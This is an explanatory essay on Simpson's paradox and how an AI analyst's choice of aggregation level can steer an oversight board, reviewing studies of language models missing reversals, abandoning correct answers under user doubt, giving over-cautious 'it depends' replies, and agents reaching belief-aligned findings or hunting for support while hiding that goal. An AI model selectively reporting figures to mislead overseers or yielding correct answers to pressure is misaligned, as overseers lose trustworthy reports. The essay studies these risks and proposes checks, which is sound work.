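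Software can try millions of divisions, far more than the dozens a person can try by hand. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that lists every reversal in a table of categorical data with a yes-or-no outcome.

The algorithm searches subsets of the data as well as the whole. In a census table, it might select people with a certain level of education, compare the share earning over $50,000 in two occupations, and then repeat the comparison separately for men and women. With n yes-or-no columns, there are n ways to choose the column that defines the two groups and n − 1 ways to choose the one that divides them. Each remaining column can be fixed at yes, fixed at no or ignored. That gives n(n − 1) × 3^(n−2) comparisons, which is 40,824 for 8 columns and about 147 billion for 20, although many of them select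 few records or none.

Yang and colleagues prove that finding all distinct reversals is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting every solution to a logical formula, which no known method can do quickly in general. To save time, their algorithm first computes outcome rates for ever narrower selections of records and groups selections that contain exactly the same records. It then tests the comparisons, skipping any that must repeat a reversal already found. For instance, if everyone in one region also attended the same hospital, dividing by region and by hospital would give the same result twice. On the real datasets, the algorithm ran 6.7 times as fast on average as testing everything, and ignoring selections with under 0.1% of the records halved the remaining time.

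They ran it on four public datasets. In the table, the last column counts reversals that merely repeat one another as a single case.

| Dataset | Records | Columns | Outcome | Reversals | Distinct reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 48,842 | 8 | Income above $50,000 | 3,880 | 3,460 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 22 | Edible or not | 6,878 | 4,931 |
| Loans | About 3 million | 12 | Loan approved | 18,330 | 16,293 |
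| Diabetes survey | 253,681 | 35 | Has diabetes | 1,464,250 | 1,065,189 |

An analyst with the diabetes data and this software would have over a million examples of the paradox to choose from. Nehmiz's 2016 slides describe real examples as rare, which may be true of published ones.

These counts need some discounting because Yang and colleagues define Simpson's paradox more broadly than the strict definition does, allowing some ties and ignoring strata in which either group has no records. Many of the reversals could also concern narrow selections that no decision depends on. An analyst who has to answer a fixed question, such as whether one treatment beat another among all patients, can't switch to comparing two occupations among people with one level of education. But with 35 columns, even one fixed comparison leaves 34 columns to divide the data by, and over 17 billion possible sets of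 them.

Some of the reversals are probably due to chance. Yang and colleagues tested each reversal by changing the outcome in a random 5% of the relevant records and checking whether the reversal survived, repeating this 10,000 times. In a second test, they changed the dividing factor in 5% of the records. They called a reversal robust if it survived at least 95% of the trials, and found that the robust share rose when they excluded selections with few records. They conclude that the reversals reflect real structure in the data and not noise. The tests support the narrower claim that many reversals would withstand a modest number of recording errors. They do not establish that the reversals would appear in a new sample of people, and a search through so many comparisons will turn up some robust-looking patterns by chance.

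This research aims to warn analysts about misleading pooled figures or to find patterns worth investigating. Yang and colleagues describe earlier systems that detect and rewrite database queries prone to the paradox, and others that rank reversals by how likely they are to surprise a user. An auditor could use such a ranked list to look for a division that a report left out. But an analyst could also sort the list by how well each reversal supports a conclusion chosen in advance, and report only the top one.

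## How a report at one level steers its reader

An analyst can steer an overseer with one obvious division of the data, without searching millions, if that division reverses the comparison and the overseer sees only the combined figures or only the divided ones. In an invented example, a company sells an AI system that carries out tasks on customers' computers, such as updating a database. The company counts an incident whenever a task causes damage, and its software labels each task low-risk or high-risk before the system starts work. After the company releases a new version, its oversight board asks an AI analyst whether the new version causes fewer incidents.

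| | Old version | New version | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks | 50 of 5,000 (1.0%) | 108 of 9,000 (1.2%) | +20% |
| High-risk tasks | 250 of 5,000 (5.0%) | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) | +20% |
| **All tasks** | 300 of 10,000 (3.0%) | 168 of 10,000 (1.68%) | −44% |

The analyst could truthfully report either the overall fall of 44%, which favours keeping the new version, or the 20% rise for both low-risk and high-risk tasks, which favours withdrawing it. The overall figure fell because high-risk tasks went from half of all tasks to a tenth.

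Chance could explain the rises for low-risk and high-risk tasks, which are only about 1.1 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. It could not explain the pooled fall, which is about six standard errors from zero. But suppose the percentages are the true underlying rates.

### Why the mix changed

If customers changed what they sent, the stratified figures are the right ones. Perhaps a bank that had sent most of the high-risk work left in the month of the release. The old version would have benefited from the easier work too. The new version comes out 20% worse on either version's tasks. On the new version's 10,000 tasks, the old version would have caused about 90 + 50 = 140 incidents, while the new version caused 168. On the old version's tasks, the new version would have caused about 60 + 300 = 360 incidents, while the old version caused 300.

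If the new version itself declined high-risk tasks, the fall in the pooled figure is part of its effect. Suppose customers still sent 9,000 requests of each kind, and the new version declined 8,000 of the high-risk ones. Risk class is then a mediator, and splitting the results by it hides the main way the new version prevents incidents. On all 18,000 requests, the old version would have caused about 540 incidents (90 on low-risk tasks and 450 on high-risk ones), more than three times as many as the new version did.

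That argument depends on what happened to the declined tasks. If customers gave all 8,000 to another system with the old version's 5% incident rate, that system would have caused about 400 incidents. The total would then be about 568, slightly more than the old version's 540, even though the company's own records would still show a fall.

Both explanations can be partly true, so the board needs to know how many high-risk tasks the new version declined. The next table compares the new version's 168 incidents with the number the old version would have caused on all the tasks customers sent, assuming that declined tasks cause no incidents elsewhere.

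| High-risk tasks declined | Expected incidents, old version | Incidents, new version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 168 | +20% |
| 560 | 168 | 168 | None |
| 2,000 | 240 | 168 | −30% |
| 8,000 | 540 | 168 | −69% |

On the tasks it accepts, the new version causes 28 more incidents than the old one would have. Each high-risk task it declines avoids 0.05 incidents on average, so it breaks even if it declines 560 of them. The 44% fall in the pooled report doesn't appear in the table because it is a fall in incidents per completed task, while the table gives the number of incidents on a fixed set of requests.

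A change in labelling could also produce the original figures. Suppose an update relabelled one kind of task from high-risk to low-risk, and the old version had handled 4,000 of these tasks with 58 incidents. Under the new labels, the old version's rates would have been 1.2% for low-risk tasks (108 of 9,000) and 19.2% for high-risk ones (192 of 1,000). The new version would have matched it on low-risk tasks and done much better on high-risk ones. The apparent rises would come entirely from relabelling, as did the improved survival at every cancer stage after the hospital bought its scanner.

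### A respectable reason for either conclusion

An analyst that favoured the new version could defend the pooled rate in a methods note by saying that it counts every incident, that neither rise within a risk class is statistically significant in the original data, and that analysts should not adjust for something the new version may have influenced. An analyst that favoured the old version could defend the rates within each risk class by saying that a fair comparison is between tasks of similar risk, that hospitals adjust for how ill their patients were, and that the software assigned each risk label before the task began.

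A statistician might accept any of these statements. Even the one about timing is not conclusive, because the new version can still change which labelled tasks remain in the log by declining some.

The board cannot choose between the two notes without knowing why the mix changed, and the table of incidents does not show why. A log of declined requests would supply most of that information. If the analyst does not have the log either, it could give both comparisons and say that the answer depends on the missing number. An analyst that wants a particular answer can instead assume, in as little as half a sentence, whichever explanation supports it.

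### What one level reveals about the other

A reader who has only the pooled rates, 3.0% and 1.68%, can't tell whether the new version did better or worse within either risk class. Suppose each version had handled 5,000 tasks in each class, and the new version had caused 28 incidents on the low-risk tasks and 140 on the high-risk ones. The pooled rates would still be 3.0% and 1.68%, but the new version's rate would be 44% lower than the old version's in both classes.

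A pooled rate is a weighted average, so the reader can infer that the new version's rate was 1.68% or lower in at least one class of task and the old version's was 3.0% or higher in at least one. This rules out only the extreme case in which the new version did worse on its safest class than the old version did on its most dangerous one.

If a report gives stratum rates without the number of tasks, readers can't tell which version has the lower pooled rate. The old version's rates run from 1.0% to 5.0% and the new version's from 1.2% to 6.0%, and because these ranges overlap, either version could have the lower pooled rate. If half of the old version's tasks were high-risk, the new version would have the lower pooled rate whenever less than 37.5% of its own tasks were high-risk. If less than 5% of the old version's tasks were high-risk, its pooled rate would be below 1.2%, and the new version's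 would be higher whatever its mix of tasks.

A report that gives only a 20% rise in the incident rate for each class is even less informative, because the reader cannot check whether the two versions' ranges of rates overlap. If the rates rose from 5.0% to 6.0% in one class and from 5.5% to 6.6% in the other, the new version's pooled rate must be higher. But if they rose from 1.0% to 1.2% and from 5.0% to 6.0%, it could be lower.

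Counts for each class are more useful than rates because a reader can add them up to get the pooled figures. A reader who has only the pooled counts can't recover the counts for each class. A board that received the full table could therefore find the reversal itself, if someone thought to add up the counts.

### How people fill the gap

Few people seem to realise that a group can have the higher rate in every subgroup without having the higher rate overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey, published in 2011, in which Bandyopadhyay and colleagues asked university students what follows when one group has the higher ratio in each of two subgroups. Only 12% correctly answered that this does not settle which group has the higher ratio overall. Students like the other 88% would probably misjudge the stratified report on incidents, for instance by assuming that the company's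 overall rate had risen.

The survey measures how common the mistake is but does not explain it. Bandyopadhyay, Raghavan and colleagues suggest in *Truths about Simpson's Paradox* (2015) that people rely on a rule that resembles two valid ones. In arithmetic, if 1.2 is more than 1.0 and 6.0 is more than 5.0, then 1.2 + 6.0 must be more than 1.0 + 5.0. Pooled rates do not work this way because they are weighted averages, not sums. In logic, a conclusion that follows from each of two possibilities also follows from "one or the other". A board member might similarly reason that the new version is worse on low-risk tasks and worse on high-risk tasks, so it must be worse overall.

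This partly answers the Stanford Encyclopedia's objection that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues had not identified the valid reasoning that people misapply, although they offer it only as a suggestion. The board member's reasoning is also partly right. If customers changed the mix, the new version is more likely to cause an incident on any given task, but the board member is wrong to expect the overall rates to show this.

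People also apply the pooled result to the subgroups. In *Inductive Reasoning and Judgment Interference*, Fiedler, Walther and colleagues (2003) gave participants information in which women were less successful than men overall but more successful at each of two universities. In the first five of eight experiments, participants generally judged that women were at a disadvantage at the individual universities too. They did so even when they were highly motivated and the researchers had prompted a suitable way of thinking about the problem.

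Participants in the other three experiments could solve the problem. In these experiments, Fiedler and colleagues made the university more noticeable and gender less so, using information about the order of events that clarified the university's causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the research as evidence that people struggle even with clear cues that the third factor matters. This is a fair description of the first five experiments but too pessimistic about the last three.

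### The effect of a label or a page break

In *Causal Paradox* (1995), Waldmann and Hagmayer tested whether a short explanation could change the conclusions people drew from the same data. They gave 36 students at the University of Tübingen a two-page list of 80 fruit samples and asked whether irradiation improved the fruit. Each line showed whether the sample had been irradiated and whether its quality was good. The table shows the share of good samples.

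| | Irradiated | Not irradiated |
|---|---|---|
| Page A | 16 of 36 (44%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Page B | 0 of 4 (0%) | 5 of 36 (14%) |
| Both pages | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

Some students learned that the pages listed two types of fruit, which irradiation was expected to affect differently. Others learned that two investigators had tested randomly assigned samples. A control group got no explanation. The students rated irradiation from −10 (strongly harmful) to +10 (strongly beneficial). The average was −4.33 in the fruit group, +5.17 in the investigator group, and +4.75 in the control group. Half the students saw a mirror image of the data, and the researchers reversed those students' scores before averaging.

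Changing the explanation therefore moved the average by 9.5 points on a 20-point range. The students used the explanation sensibly, since the type of fruit could affect quality and the choice of investigator should not, but they had no way to check it. An analyst describing the risk classes as "an internal routing label" could expect readers to ignore them, as these students ignored the investigators.

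In a second experiment, Waldmann and Hagmayer told 48 students about a new way of watering two kinds of desert plant. The pattern of results was the same as for the fruit, but this time every student knew which kind each plant was. Half read an extra sentence saying that the technique might affect the two kinds differently. The researchers also varied the layout, either giving each kind its own page or mixing the two together. These are the average ratings.

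| | With the extra sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind on its own page | −2.33 | −2.58 |
| Kinds mixed together | −3.75 | +0.83 |

The average was positive, in line with the pooled figures, only when students had neither the extra sentence nor separate pages. Adding the sentence lowered the average by 4.6 points when the kinds were mixed, and separating the kinds lowered it by 3.4 points when there was no extra sentence. These are rough estimates, with about 12 students in each cell, but they suggest that an analyst can influence a reader's conclusion by sorting a table differently, without leaving out any data.

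### Showing readers both levels

Reporting both levels shows readers the conflict, but they still have to resolve it. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical drug for a certain condition, whose label recommends it for males with the condition and for females with the condition, but not for people with the condition. A patient could read the whole label and still not know whether to take the drug.

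Ermark, Kutzner and Fiedler (2020), in *A Collective Approach to Inductive Inference & Causal Reasoning Using Simpson's Paradox*, had participants read two articles that disagreed about which of two fictitious drugs better prevented heart attacks. One article gave pooled results. The other divided them, either by blood pressure, which the drugs were designed to regulate, or by family predisposition, which no drug can change. The pooled article was right when the other divided results by blood pressure, and wrong when it divided them by family predisposition. Participants thus had the results at both levels and the causal information they needed to choose between them.

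The 31 groups of three did better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval for their success rate of 54% to 87%, but the 99 people who worked alone did not. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.6 times as high for groups as for individuals. These odds were also about 2.6 times as high when the division was by blood pressure, where the pooled article was right. The individuals may therefore not have been guessing at random, since half of them would also have been right if everyone had trusted the pooled article.

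In a follow-up, Ermark and colleagues had 93 people each choose alone before discussing the question in groups of three. The groups did not do significantly better than a majority vote of their members' earlier answers, or than the most confident member's answer. Discussion may therefore add little, although 29 usable groups are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Voting alone could not have produced the gain in the first study if the members were guessing, because a majority of three guessers is right only half the time.

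Training in statistics may also help. In experiments that Mark Schaller published in 1992, participants compared two racquetball players. The first won 20 of 80 matches in one league and 20 of 20 in another, while the second won 0 of 20 and 60 of 80. The first player did better in each league but won only 40 of 100 matches overall, compared with 60 for the second. Whether participants took the league into account depended on, among other things, their motivation, the instructions, the time they had and how relevant the league seemed.

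*Training in Statistical Reasoning Inhibits the Formation of Erroneous Group Stereotypes* (Schaller and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments on whether training could prevent people from drawing false conclusions about groups. The first randomly assigned 60 students to different conditions. As the title indicates, the training helped. But these participants had to reason about people and groups, and a board member reading an analyst's summary may never see the figures needed to apply such training.

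### Deliberate selection, motivated choice and error

Suppose the bank's departure caused the whole change in mix, so the new version really is 20% worse, but the analyst reports that incidents fell by 44%. The analyst could have arrived at that sentence in three ways.

In *deliberate selection*, the analyst knows that the board's question calls for the stratified figures but omits them to make the new version look safer. In *motivated choice*, the analyst accepts a convenient argument that it would have tested harder had the argument been inconvenient. It might decide that the new version probably declines risky tasks, and never check whether it declined any. In *plain error*, the analyst divides all incidents by all tasks because that is the usual calculation, without considering the mix of tasks.

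A person who makes a motivated choice may sincerely believe the result. Calling an AI analyst's choice motivated can mean only that training, or the wording of a request, has made the system more likely to accept some conclusions than others. It need not imply feelings or a hidden plan.

If the pooled rate had instead risen while the rates in both risk classes fell, an analyst that always used the pooled rate by mistake would report that the new version was worse. One that was trying to make the new version look good, or was merely inclined to, would probably switch to the rates by risk class and explain that a fair comparison sets like against like. The board sees only one set of data, so it cannot observe the switch.

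Telling deliberate selection from motivated choice is harder still, because the difference depends on what the analyst believed. A record of its work might show that it ran the comparison by risk class and then left it out of the report. That would rule out the simplest kind of error, but the analyst could have dropped the comparison because it sincerely thought risk class was a mediator.

Plain error should be the easiest of the three to correct. In Waldmann and Hagmayer's experiment with the mixed list, one sentence about the kinds of plant changed the average conclusion. A similar reminder would not stop an analyst who knew about the mix from deliberately leaving it out.

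Errors may not cancel out over many reports. If a company's dashboard shows only pooled rates and its customers gradually move their riskiest work elsewhere, each new version of its product can look safer than the last even if it is slightly worse at the same tasks.

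## What AI analysts do when they choose the level

An AI analyst can mislead an overseer by mistake, if it reports pooled figures without checking whether the pattern reverses within subgroups. It can also do so by trying many analyses and reporting a convenient one. Researchers have tested both, but few experiments varied only the level of aggregation.

### Missing a reversal

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* tests language models for the error with CausalPitfalls, a set of causal questions released in 2025. For the task on Simpson's paradox, the researchers generated five medical datasets of over 500 cases each. Their example has three columns, for age group, drug and recovery. Patients who took the drug recovered more often overall but less often within each age group. Age influenced both who got the drug and who recovered, so it was a confounder, and the drug was harmful.

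The questions came in five versions, each with fewer hints than the last. The easiest named the confounder, told the model to adjust for it and asked whether Simpson's paradox was present. The hardest asked only whether the treatment affected the outcome. A model got full marks if it acknowledged the confounder, correctly described the subgroup results and said that the pooled result was misleading. It got no marks if it relied on the pooled figures alone. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the answers. On confounding questions, its marks differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 8% of the maximum mark.

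Ten models took the test in two ways. In one, they read the raw data and answered without running code. In the other, they saw ten rows, wrote code to analyse the whole dataset and interpreted the code's output. These are the results for five of the stronger models, as percentages of the available marks.

| Model | Simpson's task, no code | Both confounding tasks, no code | Both confounding tasks, with code |
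|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 47% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 37% | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34% | 20% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 19% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 17% | 47% |

The last two columns average results from the Simpson's task and a task on Berkson's paradox, in which restricting the data to certain cases creates a false association. For example, two unrelated diseases can appear linked among hospital patients because either one can put a person in hospital.

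Code helped all five of these models, probably in part because it did the counting. Working out four recovery rates from 500 rows of text is hard without code, even for a model that has identified the right rates to compare. Some smaller models did worse with code, often because their programs failed to run.

Across all 15 tasks in CausalPitfalls, removing the hints lowered o4-mini's score from 61% on the easiest questions to 18% on the hardest when it answered without code, and from 57% to 33% when it used code. The hardest questions are the closest to what an overseer would ask, because an overseer who could name the confounder would need an analyst less.

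The Simpson's task is easier than real analysis in two respects. The data has three columns, so a model has only one column to divide by. Dividing is also always right, because the researchers always made the third variable a confounder. A model that divided by every available column could do well here, yet it would choose the wrong drug in the blood-pressure example, where the dividing factor is a mediator. The Berkson task, where the mistake is to condition on a collider, gives some reason to worry about this. Without code, the ten models averaged 31% on the Simpson's task and 11% on Berkson's, though the tasks had different marking schemes, so the gap is only suggestive.

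### A drink's name and a textbook example

The same researchers also tested whether a misleading name could override the data. They generated records of 200 people's health, lifestyle, health awareness and consumption of a drink. In one dataset the drink improved health, and in the other it harmed it. They presented each dataset twice, once calling the drink "HealthPlus" and once calling it "UltraSugar".

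GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that HealthPlus was beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that both drinks were beneficial. None of the three changed its conclusions when the dataset changed, so each was right in two of its four cases. Four cases per model are too few to estimate how often this happens. Still, an analyst that reads a column called "risk class" or "routing label" has to infer the column's causal role partly from its name, so it may make the same mistake.

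In another test, the models were given the Dutch grant figures and asked whether they showed a bias in favour of men. All of them either attributed the raw gap to gender or cited Simpson's paradox. The researchers, who attribute the differences to chance, marked both answers wrong. This test is weaker evidence of error than the drink test, because the figures are disputed and the models may have been repeating teaching materials that call the case Simpson's paradox.

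CausalPitfalls tested models from 2025 or earlier, which AI companies have since replaced. In experiments from 2026, agents built on newer models wrote and ran code for a hundred analyses each, and most of their reports passed expert review. Those agents did not take the CausalPitfalls test, so their results don't show how much better newer models would do on it. The results do suggest that failure to compute the stratified figures is becoming a smaller problem than the choice of which figures to report.

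### Giving up a correct answer

An analyst that starts with the right level may abandon it when a user objects. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested this with 454 short scenarios. In 304 of them, the model had to say whether someone's reasoning about an intervention was valid or flawed.

Chang gives an example of a reversal in which Department A admits a smaller share of its applicants than Department B overall, but a larger share of both science and humanities applicants. Someone asks whether Department A is less fair, and the correct response is that the overall rates do not justify that conclusion. The scenario gives the results at both levels, so a model only has to recognise the problem, which is probably easier than finding it in raw data. The models did well on the 304 scenarios when nobody pressed them. GPT-5.2 answered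 88% correctly and the older GPT-4-Turbo 98%.

Chang then applied two kinds of pressure. In the first, the user said that the conclusion seemed obvious and that colleagues agreed. Most of the models changed few answers. In the second, the user responded to every answer, right or wrong, by saying they suspected it was inaccurate and asking the model to think again. The large effects came from this second kind, although Chang's summary describes frontier models as giving way to social pressure.

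| Model | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 85% | 13% | 65% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98% | 62% | 38% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 27% | 75% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82% | 21% | 76% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 87% | 21% | 100% |

GPT-5.2, the newest of the five, was the least likely to abandon a correct answer, but the challenge still lowered its accuracy slightly. It corrected about 24 wrong answers and changed about 34 right ones to wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost always right to mostly wrong. Only GPT-3.5 improved, and it had started with many more mistakes to correct.

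Simpson's paradox accounts for 12% of the 454 scenarios, so these rates mostly reflect other problems, such as ordinary confounding and biased samples. If the rates are similar for reversals, an overseer who questions a correct report to test it may lead the AI analyst to change it to a wrong one. An overseer who dislikes the first answer could also get a different one by expressing doubt, without asking for a particular level of aggregation.

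Newer models can also be too cautious. In 100 scenarios about what would have happened under other circumstances, GPT-5.2 answered 92% of the time that the outcome depended on missing information. It correctly rejected 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for GPT-4-Turbo. "It depends" is the right answer when a table shows a reversal and there is no other information, but an overseer can't act on that answer if the analyst gives it regardless of the evidence.

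In pilot experiments, Chang also found models that identified a confounder in their written reasoning but still called the causal claim valid in their final answer. Chang proposes using a second model to check whether the answer follows from the reasoning. This could catch an analyst that worked out the right level and then reported the other one, but it would miss a consistent argument for the wrong level because the second model does not have the right answer to compare against.

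### Opposite beliefs, opposite findings

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied selection by giving AI agents the same data but opposing beliefs. They chose four questions that human researchers have disagreed about.

| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | Surveys in 46 countries, 1985–2016 | For and against immigration |
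| Does coffee affect health? | American health surveys | For and against coffee |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | Surveys of American high school students | Believer and sceptic |
| Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | Samples from 5,912 people | Believer and sceptic |

For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 the other, for a total of 160. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. Each agent's instructions included a short description of a scientist who held the assigned belief. The anti-immigration scientist, for example, wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought the evidence generally showed that immigration weakened support for redistribution. Each description ended with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none specified a result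 to reach.

Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models, or specifications, in each. It could see all its earlier results when choosing the next ten. At the end it had to pick one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

On immigration, the two groups tended to report opposite effects. The reports estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Among reports that passed a review for serious errors, the groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. An earlier study of 42 human research teams using the same surveys found a gap of 2.8 points between teams with opposing views. On the other three questions, the agents' findings also leaned towards their assigned beliefs.

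Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which left only chance associations with welfare support. The two groups still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points, so the agents' choices must have produced that gap. Similar gaps appeared when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced Claude, and when the researchers required every agent to use preset measures of immigration and welfare support.

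The records of each run show that the groups' average results were nearly the same in the first round and moved apart as the agents decided what to try next. The final pick widened the gap, because agents tended to choose a specification whose result was closer to their assigned belief than their tenth-round average was. An overseer who received only the final report would see neither step.

### Pooling countries or comparing each with itself

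The agents could pool all countries or add *country fixed effects*, which give each country its own constant in the regression. That constant absorbs everything about the country that stays the same throughout the period, such as its history or a long-standing habit of supporting public services. The regression then compares each country only with itself at other dates. An invented example with two countries shows how much this can matter.

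| | Immigrant share | Support for welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, first survey | 5% | 60% |
| Country A, second survey | 7% | 58% |
| Country B, first survey | 15% | 80% |
| Country B, second survey | 17% | 78% |

A single line through all four observations slopes upwards, with support rising by about 1.9 points for each extra point of immigrant share. With country fixed effects, the slope is −1, because support fell by two points in each country while the immigrant share rose by two. This is the same kind of reversal as in Spanos's example of schooling and income, with countries as the strata.

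Fixed effects are the better choice if some lasting feature of a country both attracts immigrants and makes its people favour welfare. They do not remove the influence of things that change over time, such as a recession that discourages immigration and raises support for unemployment benefits. They also discard all the differences between countries, which can leave little to analyse. The immigration data had roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year for 46 countries, or between two and three surveys per country on average, and a country surveyed only once provides no information about change.

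Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications that passed review, including some from agents with no assigned belief, to see how each choice affected the results. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate, meaning that more immigration went with less support for welfare. For each choice, they estimated the odds ratio for a positive result, adjusting for the other choices. The last column below gives a rough illustration by applying each odds ratio to the overall 29% rate of positive results.

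| Choice | Odds ratio for a positive result | 95% confidence interval | Share positive, starting from 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the flow of immigrants | 5.3 | 2.8 to 10.1 | 68% |
| Pool all countries | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.7 | 36% |
| Add country fixed effects | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.90 | 23% |
| Measure the stock of immigrants | 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 4% |

The level of aggregation therefore influenced the direction of the finding, but much less than the choice between counting immigrants already in a country and counting new arrivals. The odds of counting new arrivals, which favoured positive results, were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones. Across all the choices, the more positive an option's results tended to be, the more pro-immigration agents tended to favour it.

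Miao and colleagues quote two agents that got almost the same negative estimates from pooled data. The anti-immigration agent took the estimates to mean that immigration reduced support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent objected that the pooled approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to add fixed effects for country and survey year.

The second agent questioned a result that went against its assigned belief, while the first accepted one that agreed with its own, which looks like motivated choice. But the second agent's objection was sound, and its remedy did not help its side on average, since country fixed effects made positive results less likely. The agent also didn't have to come up with the idea itself, because the instructions told all the agents to vary the fixed effects and listed pooling as an option. We can't tell from two quotations how often agents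 questioned unwelcome results more than welcome ones. The divergence over ten rounds is better evidence of that, although it combines the effects of every kind of choice the agents made.

### What the reviewers accepted

Before review, another AI agent checked each final analysis for major errors and repaired its statistical tests where needed. A reviewer built on GPT-5.4 then passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. Miao and colleagues also gave each of 40 analyses to three people with PhD-level training in statistics, without telling them that AI agents had produced the work. For 31 of the 40 (78%), at least two of the three passed the analysis.

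The expert reviewers had to decide whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable way to answer the question. Their instructions said that choosing a different defensible measure, sample or model was not a mistake. The pass rates therefore show that the reviewers found most of the analyses defensible, not that they thought each agent had chosen the best level. The reviewers also saw only a summary of the chosen specification, about as detailed as a published article would give, so they could not have known about the other 99.

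Two of the summaries show how different the levels could be, and a reviewer could reasonably doubt either analysis. One used 58,270 individual respondents from 35 countries, with no country fixed effects. The other averaged the respondents into 55 combinations of country and year, from 32 countries, and added fixed effects for both. Immigration varies only by country and year, so the respondents in the first analysis share at most 70 different immigration values, which makes it less precise than its sample size suggests. In the second, fitting a constant for each of the 32 countries leaves only 23 independent pieces of information about change, before any other adjustment.

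The experts often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The AI reviewer matched the experts' majority verdict on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. If it passed about 86% of those 40, as it did of the full set, two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% at random would also agree about 70% of the time. Miao and colleagues correct for chance differently and get a moderate score of 0.52. By either measure, the AI reviewer's verdict did not reliably predict which analyses the experts would reject.

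### Holding a belief or hunting for a result

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, separated an analyst's expectations from instructions to find support for a hypothesis. They ran 4,946 analyses with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The datasets covered red cards in football, the time programmers take with and without AI assistance, and American voters' politics and television habits. For each dataset, they fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate.

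Some agents received neutral instructions, while others were told that the hypothesis was probably false or probably true. Two more groups had to look for analyses that supported it. Agents in the more extreme group had to make this their main goal, pursue it by any means, and not mention the goal in their reports.

The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher among the most determined searchers than among the sceptical agents, by 34 percentage points for the voter data and 66 for the programmers. The share differed modestly between agents that expected the hypothesis to be false and those that expected it to be true. An AI auditor that read the full record of each run rejected 57% of the runs by the most determined searchers and 21% of those by the sceptics. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the gap between these two groups but did not remove it.

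These results seem to conflict with those of Miao and colleagues, whose agents diverged without being told to search for support. Differences in design could explain this. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 specifications and choose one, so a mild preference had many chances to affect the choice. They also told the agents to recall their perspective at the start of every round. Bertran and colleagues did not set a number of attempts and mentioned the expected result only in the opening instructions. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered.

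The voter data came from surveys going back to 1948, and the agents tested whether people who watch more television news have policy positions closer to their stated ideology. They had to decide whether to pool the election years. Both viewing habits and party politics changed over those decades, so a pooled association could partly reflect differences between years. The estimates ranged from negative to positive even among analyses that passed the audit. Bertran and colleagues list pooling over time among the choices that varied, along with the number of control variables, the type of regression and the method for standard errors, but they do not estimate the separate effect of pooling.

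The largest of the three gaps, 66 points, came from a trial in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, randomly assigned programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI help. Random assignment makes large differences in task mix unlikely, so reversals probably explain little of that gap. Agents told to find support had many other options, such as removing outliers, transforming the completion times or choosing a more favourable statistical test. Seeing every level of aggregation would not have protected an overseer from those choices.

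### Where the preference came from

In both experiments on selection, the agents held a view on immigration or looked for support because the researchers instructed them to, much as a user might. The findings are therefore most relevant to users who want a particular answer or reveal an opinion while asking a question. CausalPitfalls isolates the choice of level much better, but it gives the models no reason to prefer one result over another.

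None of these four studies tests whether an AI system would choose a level to serve its own aim, such as making itself or a related model look safer. Such a test could use figures like those for the two software versions, where the pooled incident rate fell but the rate in each risk class rose. The researchers would state why the mix had changed, so that only one level answered the question, and tell the analyst that one version was a copy of itself. They would then swap the labels on the two versions and change nothing else. An analyst that followed the evidence would report the same level both times, while one that favoured its own copy would tend to switch. Over many runs, the switching would show up even if each report had a plausible justification. The test would still not distinguish deliberate selection from motivated choice.

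## Checks on the choice of level

Swapping the labels on two software versions could reveal that an AI analyst favours its own copy, but the test requires many runs and data for which someone already knows the right level of aggregation. An overseer usually has one report on one dataset and does not know which level is right. Other checks are available, though each can fail.

### Reporting both levels and the mix

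An oversight board could require every comparison of rates to include the pooled figures, the rates and case counts for each stratum, and the mix of strata. For the invented incident data, a report that followed this rule and also gave a standardised rate would contain these lines beside the counts.

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per low-risk task | 1.0% | 1.2% | +20% |
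| Incidents per high-risk task | 5.0% | 6.0% | +20% |
| High-risk share of tasks | 50% | 10% | −40 points |
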